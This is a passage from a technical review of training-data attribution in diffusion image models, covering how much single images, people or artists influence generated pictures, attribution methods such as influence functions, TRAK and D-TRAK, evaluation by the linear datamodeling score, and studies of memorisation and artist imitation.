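Retraining avoids both the loss of members and the dilution. Dai and Gifford retrained models on two sets of MNIST digits, one of 256 images and one of 1,024. For each set they trained one model on all the images and then, for each image, another model on all the others, which made 1,282 models in total. They then generated 100 pictures from each full model and computed their radii. The radii were significantly smaller for the set of 1,024, whether measured in pixels or with OpenCLIP. They found the same with pictures of clothing.

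This is good evidence that the decay is not just an artefact of ensembles. But the larger training set is only four times the size of the smaller one, whereas the training sets used for the ensembles vary in size by a factor of more than 600. The pictures are only 28 pixels wide, and networks trained on so few images often copy them. So the test mostly shows what happens as copying becomes less common, and provides little evidence about the radius at 100,000 images.

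Retrained networks also differ from run to run, even on the same data. If this variation is smaller for networks trained on 1,024 digits than for those trained on 256, the radius would shrink for that reason alone. Retraining several times on each full set would measure the variation and provide the missing comparison.

In an earlier comparison in 2024, Dai and Gifford tested whether ablation and retraining behave alike. They used 384 training images to build a 16-member ensemble and 385 separately trained models. To limit noise, they gave the separate models the same initial weights and the same order of images, with a black image in place of the missing one. For each of 1,024 generated pictures, they listed the eight training images that looked most like it and the eight whose removal changed it most.

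The two lists shared at least one image for 272 pictures with ablation and for 283 with retraining. Random lists would do so for about 159. So the images whose removal mattered most were somewhat more likely than chance to resemble the picture, to about the same degree with both methods. This comparison of the methods is rather indirect, because they could give similar counts while picking different images, and the counts can't be used to tell whether the radii are equal.

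They also removed whole classes, such as all the sevens or all the trousers, from small ensembles and from retrained models. Both methods reduced the share of generated pictures from the missing class by a similar amount.

### Other explanations for the decline

Dai and Gifford tested several further explanations by training more ensembles. The average radius fell in every test, whether measured by pixel distance or OpenCLIP.

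| What the test kept fixed or added | Collection | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| Same share of the data in every removal | MNIST | 256 to 8,192 |
| Same number of passes through the data | CelebA | 10,627 and 162,770 |
| Text prompts | CelebA | 712 to 162,770 |
| Class labels | MNIST | 256 to 8,192 |

The radius falls as the training set grows, even when each removal takes out about the same share of the data. Dai and Gifford tested this by dividing the digits at random into 96 units, so that each unit was about 1% of the data at every size. When single images are removed, the radius could fall merely because each image is a smaller share of a larger set. One image is 0.4% of a set of 256 but only 0.01% of a set of 8,192.

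The test shows that the shrinking share is not the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that a fixed share of distinctive work would lose its influence. A random 1% of the digits resembles the other 99%, and the resemblance gets closer as the groups grow from about three digits to about 85, so removing such a group should matter less and less. An artist's works are not a random sample. If a painter supplied 1% of every training set, always in the same distinctive style, the linear account gives no reason for the effect of removing that painter's work to shrink.

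In most of the experiments, ensembles for the same collection trained for roughly the same number of steps, so each image in a small set was repeated many more times. Repetition makes copying more likely, which could explain why smaller sets had larger radii. In the test with a fixed number of passes through the data, the radius was still smaller for 162,770 faces than for 10,627. The difference was much clearer when measured in pixels (p below 10⁻¹²) than with OpenCLIP (p below 0.002), so repetition may explain part of the decline in the other comparisons.

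Dai and Gifford also report significant decay when they repeat the analysis with DINOv2 and with LPIPS, which compares the features an image-recognition network computes at matching places in two pictures. In the earlier set of 23 ensembles, these measures had given weaker support, with p-values of 0.02 for LPIPS, 0.06 for DINOv2 and 0.14 for a version of DINOv2 that measures the largest change in any one patch. The patch result is a reason for some caution, because an average over the whole picture can hide a local change such as a missing ornament.

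### People, artists and prompts

The evidence on leaving out one person is fairly strong. All six of those ensembles were trained on photographs of people, and removing a person removes every photograph of them. In the largest CelebA set of the 2024 preprint, each person had about 20 photographs on average.

The evidence on leaving out an artist comes from only two ensembles, one trained on 1,336 works from MetFaces and the other on 50,000 works from ArtBench. Two ensembles are too few to separate the effect of training-set size from their other differences. MetFaces contains only faces, while ArtBench covers many subjects and styles. In the 2024 preprint, the ArtBench ensemble also had larger networks. An average artist contributed about two works to the MetFaces set (0.13% of the images) and 24 to the ArtBench set (0.05%). A better test would be to train ensembles on nested subsets of ArtBench,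 with the same artists in each.

Averages per artist also hide the most interesting cases. An artist with hundreds of works in an unusual style is much more likely to affect the pictures than one with two conventional portraits. The radius is a maximum, so it includes the first artist, but only for the pictures that the ensemble generated. If the style appears in one picture out of a thousand, a sample of 100 pictures has about a 10% chance of containing it.

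Prompts could make such pictures common. A prompt that names a person may draw on only twenty photographs, all of which are lost when that person is left out, whereas a prompt for a smiling woman with glasses draws on thousands. The text-prompted ensembles drew faces, so none of these experiments asked for a picture in a particular artist's style. The main article describes the prompts only as varied, so it is unclear whether any of them named a person in the training data. CelebA identifies people by number and labels features such as glasses and hair colour, so the model could not have learned anyone's name from captions based on those labels.

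These experiments therefore provide almost no direct evidence about requests for a picture in a named artist's style, the request that matters most to that artist.

### From 160,000 images to a billion

Commercial generators train on up to about a billion images, about 6,000 times as many as the largest ensemble here. Dai and Gifford argue that it is practically impossible to attribute such a model's pictures to a single image, person or artist, because the radius has already fallen considerably at 10,000 to 100,000 images.

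The 2024 preprint extrapolates from a power law to predict an average pixel distance of about 7 for a model trained on 100 million images, a change that Dai and Gifford consider imperceptible. They computed distances on images of 256 × 256 pixels. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 7 could mean that every value changes by about 1.6%, which would be hard to see. But the same distance could also come from a patch of 20 × 20 pixels in which every value changes by a fifth of the full range, enough to alter a signature.

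Even if the average continues to fall, the trend may not hold for every picture. The collections behind commercial models include many rare subjects, and a subject with five images still has only five after more photographs of dogs are added. The networks are also far larger, and Bonnaire and colleagues found that wider networks start copying their training images sooner. Dai and Gifford accept that there are exceptions, and cite earlier work in which a model trained on about a billion images produced near-copies of training images at a rate of around one in a million.

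Most pictures from a very large model would probably change little if one typical image, person or artist were left out of the training data. The experiments support this for generic pictures, and the theory in the previous section gives an independent reason to expect it. The evidence that every picture would change little is much weaker.

### Redundancy as the explanation

Dai and Gifford conjecture that attribution decays because the training set is redundant. Important features are spread over many images, so the model can still learn them when one image is left out. With little data, the remaining images can't make up for the missing one, and single units become important. This fits the patch account, in which small pieces of pictures recur even when whole pictures don't.

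In a small experiment, Murata and colleagues tested a model that combines a separate add-on network for each source. They added near-duplicates of two of its invented characters. With all sources available, the right character appeared in 75% of the relevant pictures. The figure was 73% or 76% when either the original or its near-duplicate was removed, and zero when both were. The pictures therefore depended on the pair, even though removing either one alone suggested no dependence. The method is designed to let a similar source take over, so the result doesn't show that this happens with ordinary training.

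Dai and Gifford suggest that, if the conjecture holds, deduplication (removing repeated images before training) may enlarge the radius, because it also removes substitutes. One might expect the radius to shrink, since deduplication usually reduces memorisation.

Deduplication could increase or reduce the radius, probably depending on whether all copies of an image are removed together. Suppose a painting appears 50 times in a training set. If all 50 copies count as the painter's work, leaving out the painter removes them all, and the repetition makes a large change more likely. Deduplication should then reduce the radius. If each copy counts as a separate unit, removing one leaves 49 substitutes, so deduplication should increase the radius. An experiment could test both cases by training ensembles on sets of equal size with and without repeated images. If deduplication makes little difference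 in either case, the important redundancy must lie in features that different images share, which deduplication would leave in place.

Dai and Gifford expect other kinds of generative model to show attribution decay too, because redundancy is a property of the data. Whether large language models do is still an open question, according to MIT. Dai and Gifford also consider whether choosing a different unit would avoid the decay. Treating the entire training set as one unit would, since every picture depends on it. Their results for persons and artists suggest that any useful unit would have to be larger than one artist's work, perhaps a whole school of painters whose work can substitute for one another's but not for anyone else's.

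## Can attribution scores tell which training images mattered?

Attribution scores can find groups of training images whose removal changes a picture more than removing other images would. The main tests removed 1,000 images at once, a fifth of the training set, so they are weak evidence about any single image.

An attribution score estimates how much one training image influenced one output. Most methods compute it from a finished model, which takes far less computation than retraining without each image in turn. These methods score every training image, so they always produce a ranking, even when removing any one of those images would have left the output unchanged.

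### Influence functions

Influence functions, which come from classical statistics, estimate what removing one training image would do. Let L(x) be the denoising loss on an image x, averaged over noise levels, and let y be a generated picture. The score of training image xᵢ is

τᵢ = ∇L(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(xᵢ)

The gradient ∇L(xᵢ) lists, for each of the network's weights, how the loss on xᵢ would change if that weight increased slightly. At the end of training, the gradients of all the images ideally sum to zero. Removing xᵢ upsets this balance, so the weights shift. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and multiplying ∇L(xᵢ) by its inverse gives the direction and relative size of the shift. The factor ∇L(y) converts the shift into a change in the loss on y.

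Dividing the score by the number of training images gives the predicted increase in that loss. A positive score therefore means that the model would be worse at denoising y if it had been trained without xᵢ.

To check the estimate's accuracy, suppose a model with a single weight θ learns the average of 1, 2 and 6 by minimising the mean of ½(θ − x)², so θ = 3 and H = 1. The gradient for the 6 is −3, so the formula predicts that removing the 6 changes the weight by −3/3 = −1, to 2. The true new average is 1.5. The formula misses a third of the change because it still uses the curvature of all three points. With N points, it would miss only 1/N of the change.

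The formula is harder to apply to neural networks. It assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, which isn't true of large networks. H is also very large. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, used a network with 35.7 million weights, for which H would have about 1.3 quadrillion entries. Inverting such a matrix is numerically unstable and takes a great deal of computation.

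### TRAK, D-TRAK and their successors

TRAK, a 2023 method for image classifiers, makes the calculation manageable with two shortcuts. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix P, which compresses it to a much shorter list φ(x) = Pᵀ∇L(x) while roughly preserving the angles between gradients. It then replaces H with a matrix computed from the compressed gradients. If Φ has one row φ(xᵢ) for each training image, the score is

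τᵢ = φ(y)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ + λI)⁻¹ φ(xᵢ)

where the constant λ stabilises the inversion. Zheng and colleagues compressed each gradient to 32,768 numbers, so the matrix had about a billion entries. Its inverse plays down whatever many training images have in common. An image therefore gets a high score mainly for sharing something with y that few other images share.

D-TRAK is a variant of TRAK that Zheng and colleagues found partly by accident. Let ε be the noise in a noisy image and ε̂ the network's estimate of it. TRAK uses the gradient of the loss ‖ε̂ − ε‖², while D-TRAK uses the gradient of ‖ε̂‖², the squared size of the estimate. D-TRAK predicted the effects of changing the training data much better, though there is no theoretical reason to prefer it, since ‖ε̂‖² does not depend on whether the estimate is right. Zheng and colleagues also tried a range of mixtures of ε̂ and ε, and the one that corresponds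 to TRAK performed worst.

One explanation, from *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024), is that two networks can have the same loss on a picture and still estimate different noise, which would lead to different pictures. The paper's method, DAS, therefore estimates how much the network's output would change, without using the loss.

Another approach is to unlearn the output. It adjusts the trained network to make it worse at denoising y, then checks which training images the network has also become worse at. For a small adjustment ηH⁻¹∇L(y), the loss on xᵢ rises by about

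η ∇L(xᵢ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(y)

This is η times the influence function, because H is symmetric. Unlearning the generated image therefore gives nearly the same score, without computing a separate gradient for every training image. The mirrored unlearning method mentioned earlier works this way.

### Scores without a model

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, score training images without using the model. They start from Kamb and Ganguli's formula for a denoiser that copies patch by patch. The method adds noise to the generated picture and compares each noisy patch p with every patch u in the training set. It weights each training patch in proportion to exp( −‖p − u‖² / 2σ² ), just as the copying denoiser weights whole images. To score a training image, the method adds up that image's 100 largest weights for each patch of the picture, sums over all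 positions, and averages over five noise levels. It also makes the comparison at half resolution, because the best patch size depends on the amount of noise.

An outsider could use this method on a company's private model if the training images were available. But it gives the same scores for every model trained on those images, so it can't detect that one model memorised a picture and another did not. The weights for each patch also add up to 1 across the training set, so the total credit is always the same, whether or not any image was necessary.

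### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers usually check attribution scores by testing whether the scores predict how retrained models behave. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, does this with random subsets of the training data. For each subset, an experimenter adds up the attribution scores of its images, trains a model on the subset, and measures how well the model denoises y. The LDS is the rank correlation between the sums and the measurements across subsets.

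Suppose there are four training images, A, B, C and D, with attribution scores of 5, 3, 1 and 0. An experimenter trains models on four of the possible pairs:

| Training images | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| B and D | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| C and D | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The squared differences between the ranks add up to 2. The rank correlation for M subsets is 1 − 6 × (that sum) / (M(M² − 1)). With M = 4, this gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, or 80%.

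Real methods score much lower. Zheng and colleagues used 64 random subsets, each with half of the training images, and trained three models on each. These are the results for generated pictures, in percent, with Zhao, Du and colleagues' figures for their own method on the same pictures:

| Method | CelebA (5,000 images) | CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel similarity | −4.38 | 2.61 |
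| CLIP similarity | 3.03 | 1.69 |
| Nonparametric | 13.92 | 7.41 |
| TRAK | 14.71 | 10.33 |
| D-TRAK | 21.47 | 16.11 |

DAS raised the CelebA figure to 30.68, which is real progress since 2023 but still a weak correlation. All the methods in the table that use the model or patches did worse on the larger training set, which is discouraging for their use on a billion images. Zheng and colleagues tried many values of λ on the benchmark itself and reported the best result, so their figures for TRAK and D-TRAK somewhat overstate how well those methods work.

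Zhao, Du and colleagues say their method closely matches gradient-based ones, but their comparison uses D-TRAK figures computed from only 10 noise levels (16.84 for CelebA and 11.05 for CIFAR-10). With 100 noise levels, as in the table, D-TRAK is clearly ahead.

The LDS can also be uninformative about features that are common in the data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, point out that a random half of the training set may still contain plenty of images with a given feature. Models retrained on such halves then all draw the feature equally well, so correctly finding its sources doesn't raise a method's LDS.

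They instead tested whether the highest-scoring images were of the right kind, and the methods ranked differently. On animals and plants from CIFAR-100, 45% of D-TRAK's top five images came from the same broader group as the generated picture, compared with 12% for DAS. On paintings in five styles, DAS found the right style 95% of the time and D-TRAK 63%. In a test with coloured shapes, D-TRAK nearly always found images of the right colour but almost never the right shape. A method good at one of these tasks may therefore be poor at another. Finding images of the right kind also doesn't prove that they influenced the picture.

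### Removing the top 1,000 images

A more direct test is to remove the highest-scoring images, retrain the model and generate the picture again from the same noise. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues did this for 60 pictures from each of three collections, including CIFAR-2, which contains the cars and horses from CIFAR-10, and ArtBench-2, which contains ukiyo-e prints and post-impressionist paintings. For each picture, they removed the top 1,000 images, or 20% of the 5,000-image training set.

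These are the median distances between the original and the new pictures, together with the later results for DAS:

| Method | CIFAR-2 | CelebA | ArtBench-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 5.90 | 11.02 | 168.37 |
| D-TRAK | 8.97 | 15.07 | 187.61 |
| DAS | 10.58 | – | 203.76 |

Zheng and colleagues measured the ArtBench-2 distances on the compressed images that Stable Diffusion works with, not on pixels, so those distances can only be compared with each other. The CIFAR-2 and CelebA distances depend on image size. If colour values run from 0 to 1, D-TRAK's removals changed a typical value by about 16% of the full range for CIFAR-2 and 14% for CelebA, compared with about 11% and 10% for TRAK's removals.

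Zheng and colleagues also removed 1,000 random images as a baseline. They plotted the distances but gave no medians, and they report that the CIFAR-2 and CelebA pictures looked almost the same after this removal. In one example, a car was still a car after random removal and after TRAK's removal, but became something between a car and a horse after D-TRAK's. Every method removed the same number of images, so apart from chance, the differences between the rows must come from which images each method chose.

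Georgiev and colleagues had already found that removing TRAK's top 200, 500 or 1,000 images changed the distribution of outputs more than removing the images most similar by CLIP or pixels. In a 2025 test, the nonparametric method beat both CLIP similarity and D-TRAK. Its median distances were 8.43 on CIFAR-2 and 14.38 on CelebA, compared with 6.68 and 10.30 for CLIP similarity and 7.68 and 13.18 for D-TRAK. But D-TRAK had scored much higher in 2023, at 8.97 and 15.07, possibly because the 2025 test used fewer noise levels. The nonparametric method's lead over D-TRAK is therefore uncertain.

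The art results have a further limitation. The ArtBench-2 model was a version of Stable Diffusion with a small add-on trained on the 5,000 artworks. Retraining replaced only the add-on, so the model kept anything that Stable Diffusion had already learned from the same artists.

### Targeted and random deletion in 2026

In October 2026, Zhang, Yang and colleagues also compared targeted with random deletion on ArtBench-2. Their method, CADT, measures how the network's internal activity responds to a chosen feature, such as a style, as denoising proceeds. It gives high scores to training images that produce a response similar to the generated picture's.

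They first deleted either all the works in one style, which made up half of the training set, or the same number of works chosen at random, half from each style. They then retrained the models and measured their error in estimating noise. Compared with random deletion, deleting a style raised the error on that style more than on the other, by about 0.0013 for ukiyo-e and 0.0015 for post-impressionism. A network that always estimated zero noise would have an error of about 1. This confirms that it matters which images are missing, but it doesn't test the attribution scores.

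A second experiment compared deleting CADT's highest-scoring images with deleting equally many random ones, and repeated the retraining for both. Deleting the high-scoring images moved the weights further during training and shifted the distribution of finished models, while random deletions had smaller and less consistent effects. Repeating the runs makes this more convincing than a single comparison, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues give no effect sizes. They also measured losses and weights, not finished pictures, which can look nearly the same even when the weights differ.

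The random deletions used as a control took equal numbers of images from both styles. If CADT's top images came mostly from one style, much of the difference could be due to the loss of that style, and deleting random images of that style might have had as much effect. A control that deleted random images from the same style would settle this.

### How training randomness blurs the results

The effect of one image is so small compared with the chance differences between training runs that even hundreds of models may not reveal it.

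Zheng and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-2 with up to 512 models, each trained on a random half of the images. For each training image, they compared the average loss on y between the models trained on it and the rest. These estimates had an LDS of 4.12 on generated pictures with 64 models. With 512 models, the LDS rose to 12.97, half of what D-TRAK achieved with one model.

The reason is statistical. With 512 models, each average covers about 256 of them, so the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about

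s · √(1/256 + 1/256) ≈ 0.09s

where s is the standard deviation of the loss between models. An image whose effect is much smaller than 9% of s gets lost in the noise. Halving the error takes four times as many models.

Training randomness also limits how high the LDS can go. If it added as much variance to the measurements as the choice of subset does, even perfect predictions would reach a correlation of only about 0.71. Averaging three models per subset, as Zheng and colleagues did, would raise this limit to about 0.87. Low scores are therefore partly due to noise in the measurements, though noise on this scale would not explain a score of 20 or 30%.

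Averaging works for a quantity such as the loss but is less useful for pictures, because the average of a sailing boat and a steamship is a blur. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead ask how removing data changes the whole distribution of outcomes over training runs, an approach called distributional training data attribution.

To see why this matters, suppose that retraining on a full collection gives a sailing boat half the time and a steamship the other half, from the same noise and prompt. Without one painter's work, it gives a sailing boat 90% of the time. If an experimenter compares one model of each kind, the pictures show different ships with probability

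0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5

Two models trained on the full collection also disagree half the time. So even though the removal makes the steamship five times rarer, comparing pairs of pictures would show no effect, however many pairs the experimenter collected. Counting how often the steamship appears in each group would show the effect after a few dozen runs.

### Attribution by resemblance

The simplest way to attribute a picture is to name the training image that looks most like it. To test how often this goes wrong, Dai and Gifford found the closest training image, removed the unit it belonged to, and generated the picture again with the remaining members of their ensemble. They counted the attribution as false if the new picture was still closest to the removed unit, because the model no longer had access to that unit.

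Switching off half the ensemble can change the picture slightly and make another unit the closest, so a change in the closest unit doesn't prove that the attribution was right. To correct for this, Dai and Gifford also removed a random other unit. Let p₁ be the probability that the attribution stays the same when they remove the attributed unit, and p₂ the probability that it stays the same when they remove a random other unit.

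Now let A mean that the attribution is correct, and B that some unrelated disturbance changes it. The attribution can survive the removal of its own unit only if it was false and no disturbance changed it, so p₁ = P(not A and not B). The random removal gives p₂ = P(not B). If A and B are independent,

p₁ = P(not A) · p₂, so P(not A) = p₁/p₂

This ratio is the false attribution rate. If p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.8, three quarters of the attributions are false.

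The independence assumption could easily fail, because a picture that resembles several training images about equally may be both more likely to have a false attribution and more easily disturbed. But whatever the relation between A and B, at least p₁ of the attributions are false and at least p₂ − p₁ are correct, so the true rate in the example must lie between 60% and 80%. The range is wider when p₂ is low.

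Dai and Gifford found that, among their 24 ensembles, the estimated rate was higher for those trained on more data, whether they measured resemblance in pixels or with OpenCLIP. Because these ensembles used different image collections, Dai and Gifford also trained two series of 62 ensembles on subsets of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The rate rose almost steadily with the size of the training set in both series, though at different speeds.

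This is useful support for attribution decay because the false attribution rate, unlike the counterfactual radius, corrects for the loss of ensemble members. It does so because removing a random unit switches off as many members as removing the attributed one.

"False" here means only that the picture would have resembled that image most closely anyway. The image could still have affected the picture's colours or some detail.

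Resemblance is also a poor way to judge other attribution methods, because an approximation can evidently produce more plausible-looking attributions than the calculation it approximates. In 2024, Dai and Gifford tested a shortcut that uses a picture's derivatives to estimate the effect of switching off ensemble members, much as influence functions estimate the effect of removing an image. The shortcut's eight most influential images included one of the eight most similar images for 838 of 1,024 pictures, compared with 272 for actually switching members off.

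### Why groups can matter when single images don't

Dai and Gifford point out that researchers test most attribution methods by removing many influential images at once, rather than by leaving out one unit. The results of these removal tests may therefore be compatible with attribution decay, since images can matter as a group even if no single image matters much.

The linear account from earlier makes the difference concrete. Suppose k images in a large training set contain some pattern, all equally strongly, and as often in one direction as in the other so that the average image is unaffected. The amount of the pattern in the model's pictures is then proportional to √k. Removing one of the images reduces it by a fraction of

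1 − √( (k − 1)/k ) ≈ 1/(2k)

For k = 1,000, this is 0.05%, too small to notice, but removing all 1,000 images eliminates the pattern. A method that recognises the pattern could therefore do very well in a test that removes the top 1,000 images, even though removing any one of them would have almost no effect.

The example also shows why adding up scores can be misleading. The 1,000 individual effects add up to only 50%, half of the true effect of removing the whole group. Each image's effect is small because the other 999 are still in the training set, but removing the group removes those too. The gap can be much larger if a few images are enough for the model to learn a feature fully. Removing one image from the group, or even most of them, would then change nothing. Shapley values try to answer a separate question, which is how to divide the credit within such a group.

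A high score is therefore reasonable evidence that an image belongs to a group that matters, but not that the picture would have been different without that one image. It is also unclear how well the scores work for groups as small as one artist's output. The removal tests took out 20% of the data, whereas the average artist in Dai and Gifford's ArtBench ensemble contributed about 0.05%. A useful test would remove each picture's 25 highest-scoring images from a set of 50,000, retrain many times, and compare the resulting distribution of pictures with the distribution after removing 25 random images in the same style.

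## Which small changes to the training data do change the pictures?

Removing a small part of the training data can change a picture a lot if few other images fit the prompt. This can happen when the model has memorised an image, when the prompt names a person or an artist, or when someone has fine-tuned the model on a handful of pictures. People can also deliberately alter training images to change what a model draws. Most experiments that left out one unit of training data used generic pictures, so they provide little evidence about these cases.

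The copying denoiser helps explain why the request matters. If every training image has a caption, the denoiser with the lowest possible loss for the prompt c gives the image xᵢ a weight

wᵢ proportional to kᵢ · exp( −‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ² )

where kᵢ is the number of copies of xᵢ with the caption c. A real network also learns from similar captions, so kᵢ is better thought of as the number of copies that fit the prompt. An average artist's 24 works in Dai and Gifford's ArtBench set are a tiny share of the images that fit a general prompt, but they may be the only ones that fit a prompt with the artist's name.

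### Memorised images

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nasr, Hayes and colleagues ran the best-known search for copies in a large generator. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in the training set of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in all. Each picture started from different noise, which normally gives a different result, so they flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 pictures were nearly identical. They then compared the flagged pictures with the training images and found 94 images that the model had reproduced to within a strict pixel distance. A check by eye raised the total to 109.

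The 94 copies amount to about one for every 3,700 captions tried. Ordinary prompts would presumably produce fewer, since these captions belonged to the most repeated images. But the search would miss an image that the model copied in only a few of the 500 attempts. Most of the copied images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, though 100 images are still less than one in a million of the 160 million in the set. Photographs of a recognisable person made up 58% of the copies, and art other than logos and posters made up no more than 11%.

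Google's Imagen, a larger model, copied training images more often than Stable Diffusion did. It reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images that Nasr and colleagues tried. It also reproduced 3 of 500 unusual images that appeared only once in its training set, whereas Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. Removing any one of those three images from the training set would probably have prevented Imagen from copying it, although nobody retrained the model to check.

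Removing one copy of a heavily duplicated image should make almost no difference. Suppose a noisy picture is equally close to an image with 100 copies and an image with one. The duplicated image gets 100/101 of the weight, or 99.01%. Removing one copy lowers that to 99.00%, while removing all 100 lowers it to zero. Having k copies has the same effect as reducing the image's squared distance from the noisy picture by 2σ² ln k, so the advantage is largest at heavy noise, early in sampling.

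Another experiment by Nasr and colleagues supports this. They trained 16 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and used a model's loss on an image to guess whether it had been trained on that image. They correctly identified 71% of the training images while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. A single image therefore often has a measurable effect on the denoiser, even if the generated pictures look the same. The images that were easiest to identify looked very different from the rest of CIFAR-10. The hardest all had an identical copy in the dataset, which could be in the training half even when the image itself was not.

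*From Modes to Memories* (2026) isolates the effect of duplication by comparing two models trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, one with extra copies of 64 of them. Eight images appeared twice, another eight appeared 8 times, and so on up to 800 times. Of 50,000 pictures from the model trained with the extra copies, 16,605 (33%) were copies of a duplicated image. All the copies made up about 20% of the enlarged training set, so the model drew those images more often than their share of the data would suggest.

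Images that appeared once in the training set had a median of 0.142 on the study's measure of memorisation, barely above the 0.137 for images outside the set. Images with eight or more copies had medians between 1.04 and 1.43. The large increase in this experiment came somewhere between one copy and eight, and removing a single file might matter in that range.

*Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) found with CIFAR-10 that a model can memorise duplicated images and still draw new pictures the rest of the time. Its outputs then fall into two separate groups by their similarity to the training images, which an average similarity would hide.

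Duplication doesn't fully explain which images a model copies. Imagen copied three images that appeared only once in its training data, so heavy duplication isn't always necessary. Early searches had suggested that it was necessary but not sufficient, according to *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023). *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes more generally that memorisation of an image depends on how well the training data cover the region around it. On this account, an isolated image is at risk even without duplicates, because the model has no similar images to learn from.

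Models can also memorise parts of images. *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measured copying region by region and found more than whole-image tests had suggested. But memorised parts don't always make a picture sensitive to removing a training image. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) found that models whose training stops before complete memorisation tend to reproduce the most common features of the data. Many images contain those features, so removing one image should rarely affect them.

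### Do newer models still copy?

Newer models trained on deduplicated data copy whole images much less often, according to *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026). *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models* (2024) also found weaker memorisation in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and attributed it to the removal of duplicates. Some memorised images came out reliably, some by chance and some hardly ever.

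No comparable rate exists for the newest generators. *Finding DoRI* (2025) notes that Stable Diffusion 1.4 is the only model with a comprehensive public list of prompts that trigger copies.

The closest substitute is a study of famous works, *The Persistence of Cultural Memory*. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025) gave five models the titles of 767 paintings, album covers, films and other works, leaving out titles that contain names. When a picture evoked the original, they divided it into 16 patches and counted those that closely matched any patch of the original. Exact copies scored 97% on this measure and unrelated pictures 2%.

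For paintings, album covers and photographs, the average was 28% for Imagen 4, 17% for Stable Diffusion 3 and 11% for Flux Schnell. Fairly recent models therefore still reuse parts of well-known images. But famous works exist in many reproductions, so deleting any one file would hardly change the pictures.

### When the prompt names someone

Removing a painter's works from the training data could greatly change the picture a model draws when prompted with the painter's name, even if similar works by other painters remain. For example, Isaac Levitan and Ivan Shishkin both painted Russian landscapes. *When Style Similarity Scores Fail* (Frochte, 2026) found that, on a common measure of style, Levitan's works resemble Shishkin's more than they resemble each other. Without Levitan's works, a model could still learn to paint that kind of landscape from Shishkin's, but it might have no captions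 from which to learn that "Levitan" refers to such landscapes.

Early versions of Stable Diffusion had learned many such links. *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists* (2023) found that, for 63 of 70 artists, pictures made with the artist's name were significantly closer to that artist's real work than pictures made with other names. When the researchers assigned the real images to artists at random, this was true for 16 of the 70.

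*How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many training images a model needs for such imitation. It compares people and artists within existing models instead of retraining models with different numbers of images, which would cost an estimated $10 million for one person with 100,000 images.

They collected four sets of 400 names and generated 1,000 pictures for each name. They also counted the training images that had the name in the caption and, according to a recognition network, really showed that person's face or that artist's style. The imitation score was the average similarity between the generated pictures and those training images. After sorting the names by number of images, they used a standard algorithm to find the first point at which the average score jumped. They call this number the imitation threshold:

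| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

These are small numbers for models trained on billions of images, so one person's photographs can evidently have a large effect on the pictures drawn from prompts with that person's name. But the thresholds come from comparing different people, so they don't show what would happen if 10 of one artist's 120 images were removed. The method assumes that nothing else affects both the number of images and the imitation score, and that every image contributes equally. The second assumption is doubtful, as Verma and colleagues acknowledge. Cacee Cobb appears in 706 training images but alone in only six, and the model imitated her poorly. The algorithm also looks for a jump between flat levels, so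 it could report a threshold even if imitation improved gradually.

Human judgements agreed fairly well with the estimates. For 40 celebrities, half of them below the threshold, participants' ratings put them on the predicted side 82.5% of the time. For 20 art styles the agreement was 95%, but only one expert judged them.

The art thresholds also depend on a style score called CSD, which compares embeddings from a network trained on style labels. Frochte found that, for 20 of 89 artists, the artist's works were typically closer on this score to another artist's works than to each other. In a test with four generators, the intended artist ranked first for 88 of 95 pictures when the score could separate that artist from the others, but for only 1 of 92 when it could not. Some pictures that appear to imitate one artist may therefore be imitating a whole tradition.

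Spelling can matter too. The model imitated the actress Thandiwe Newton well, although only 172 training images were captioned with that spelling. Another 12,177 captions used "Thandie Newton", and the model's text encoder treats the two names as almost the same. An experimenter who deleted only the images captioned "Thandiwe Newton" would leave nearly all the evidence about her face in place.

Knowledge about a name can also come from the text encoder, the network that turns a prompt into numbers. Stable Diffusion 1 uses CLIP's text encoder, which was trained separately on captioned images. Removing a painter from the generator's training set doesn't remove that painter from CLIP's training set, so retraining only the generator may understate how much the picture depended on the painter.

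### What happens when the name is unfamiliar?

*NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared the faces that four existing models from the Stable Diffusion XL and Flux families drew for 1,269 public figures and for an invented name paired with each, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. The invented names usually gave plausible faces that varied from one noise array to the next. Famous people's faces were more consistent and more like the real person. Likeness increased with fame, measured by views of the person's Wikipedia page, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53.

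This suggests that if every photograph of a celebrity such as Jodie Foster were missing from the training data, a prompt with her name would probably give an invented woman's face. Alper and colleagues could not tell real names from invented ones by the pictures for the least famous tenth of the names, so leaving those people out would probably change the pictures much less. The comparison used existing models, though, and fame is only a rough guide to the number of training images.

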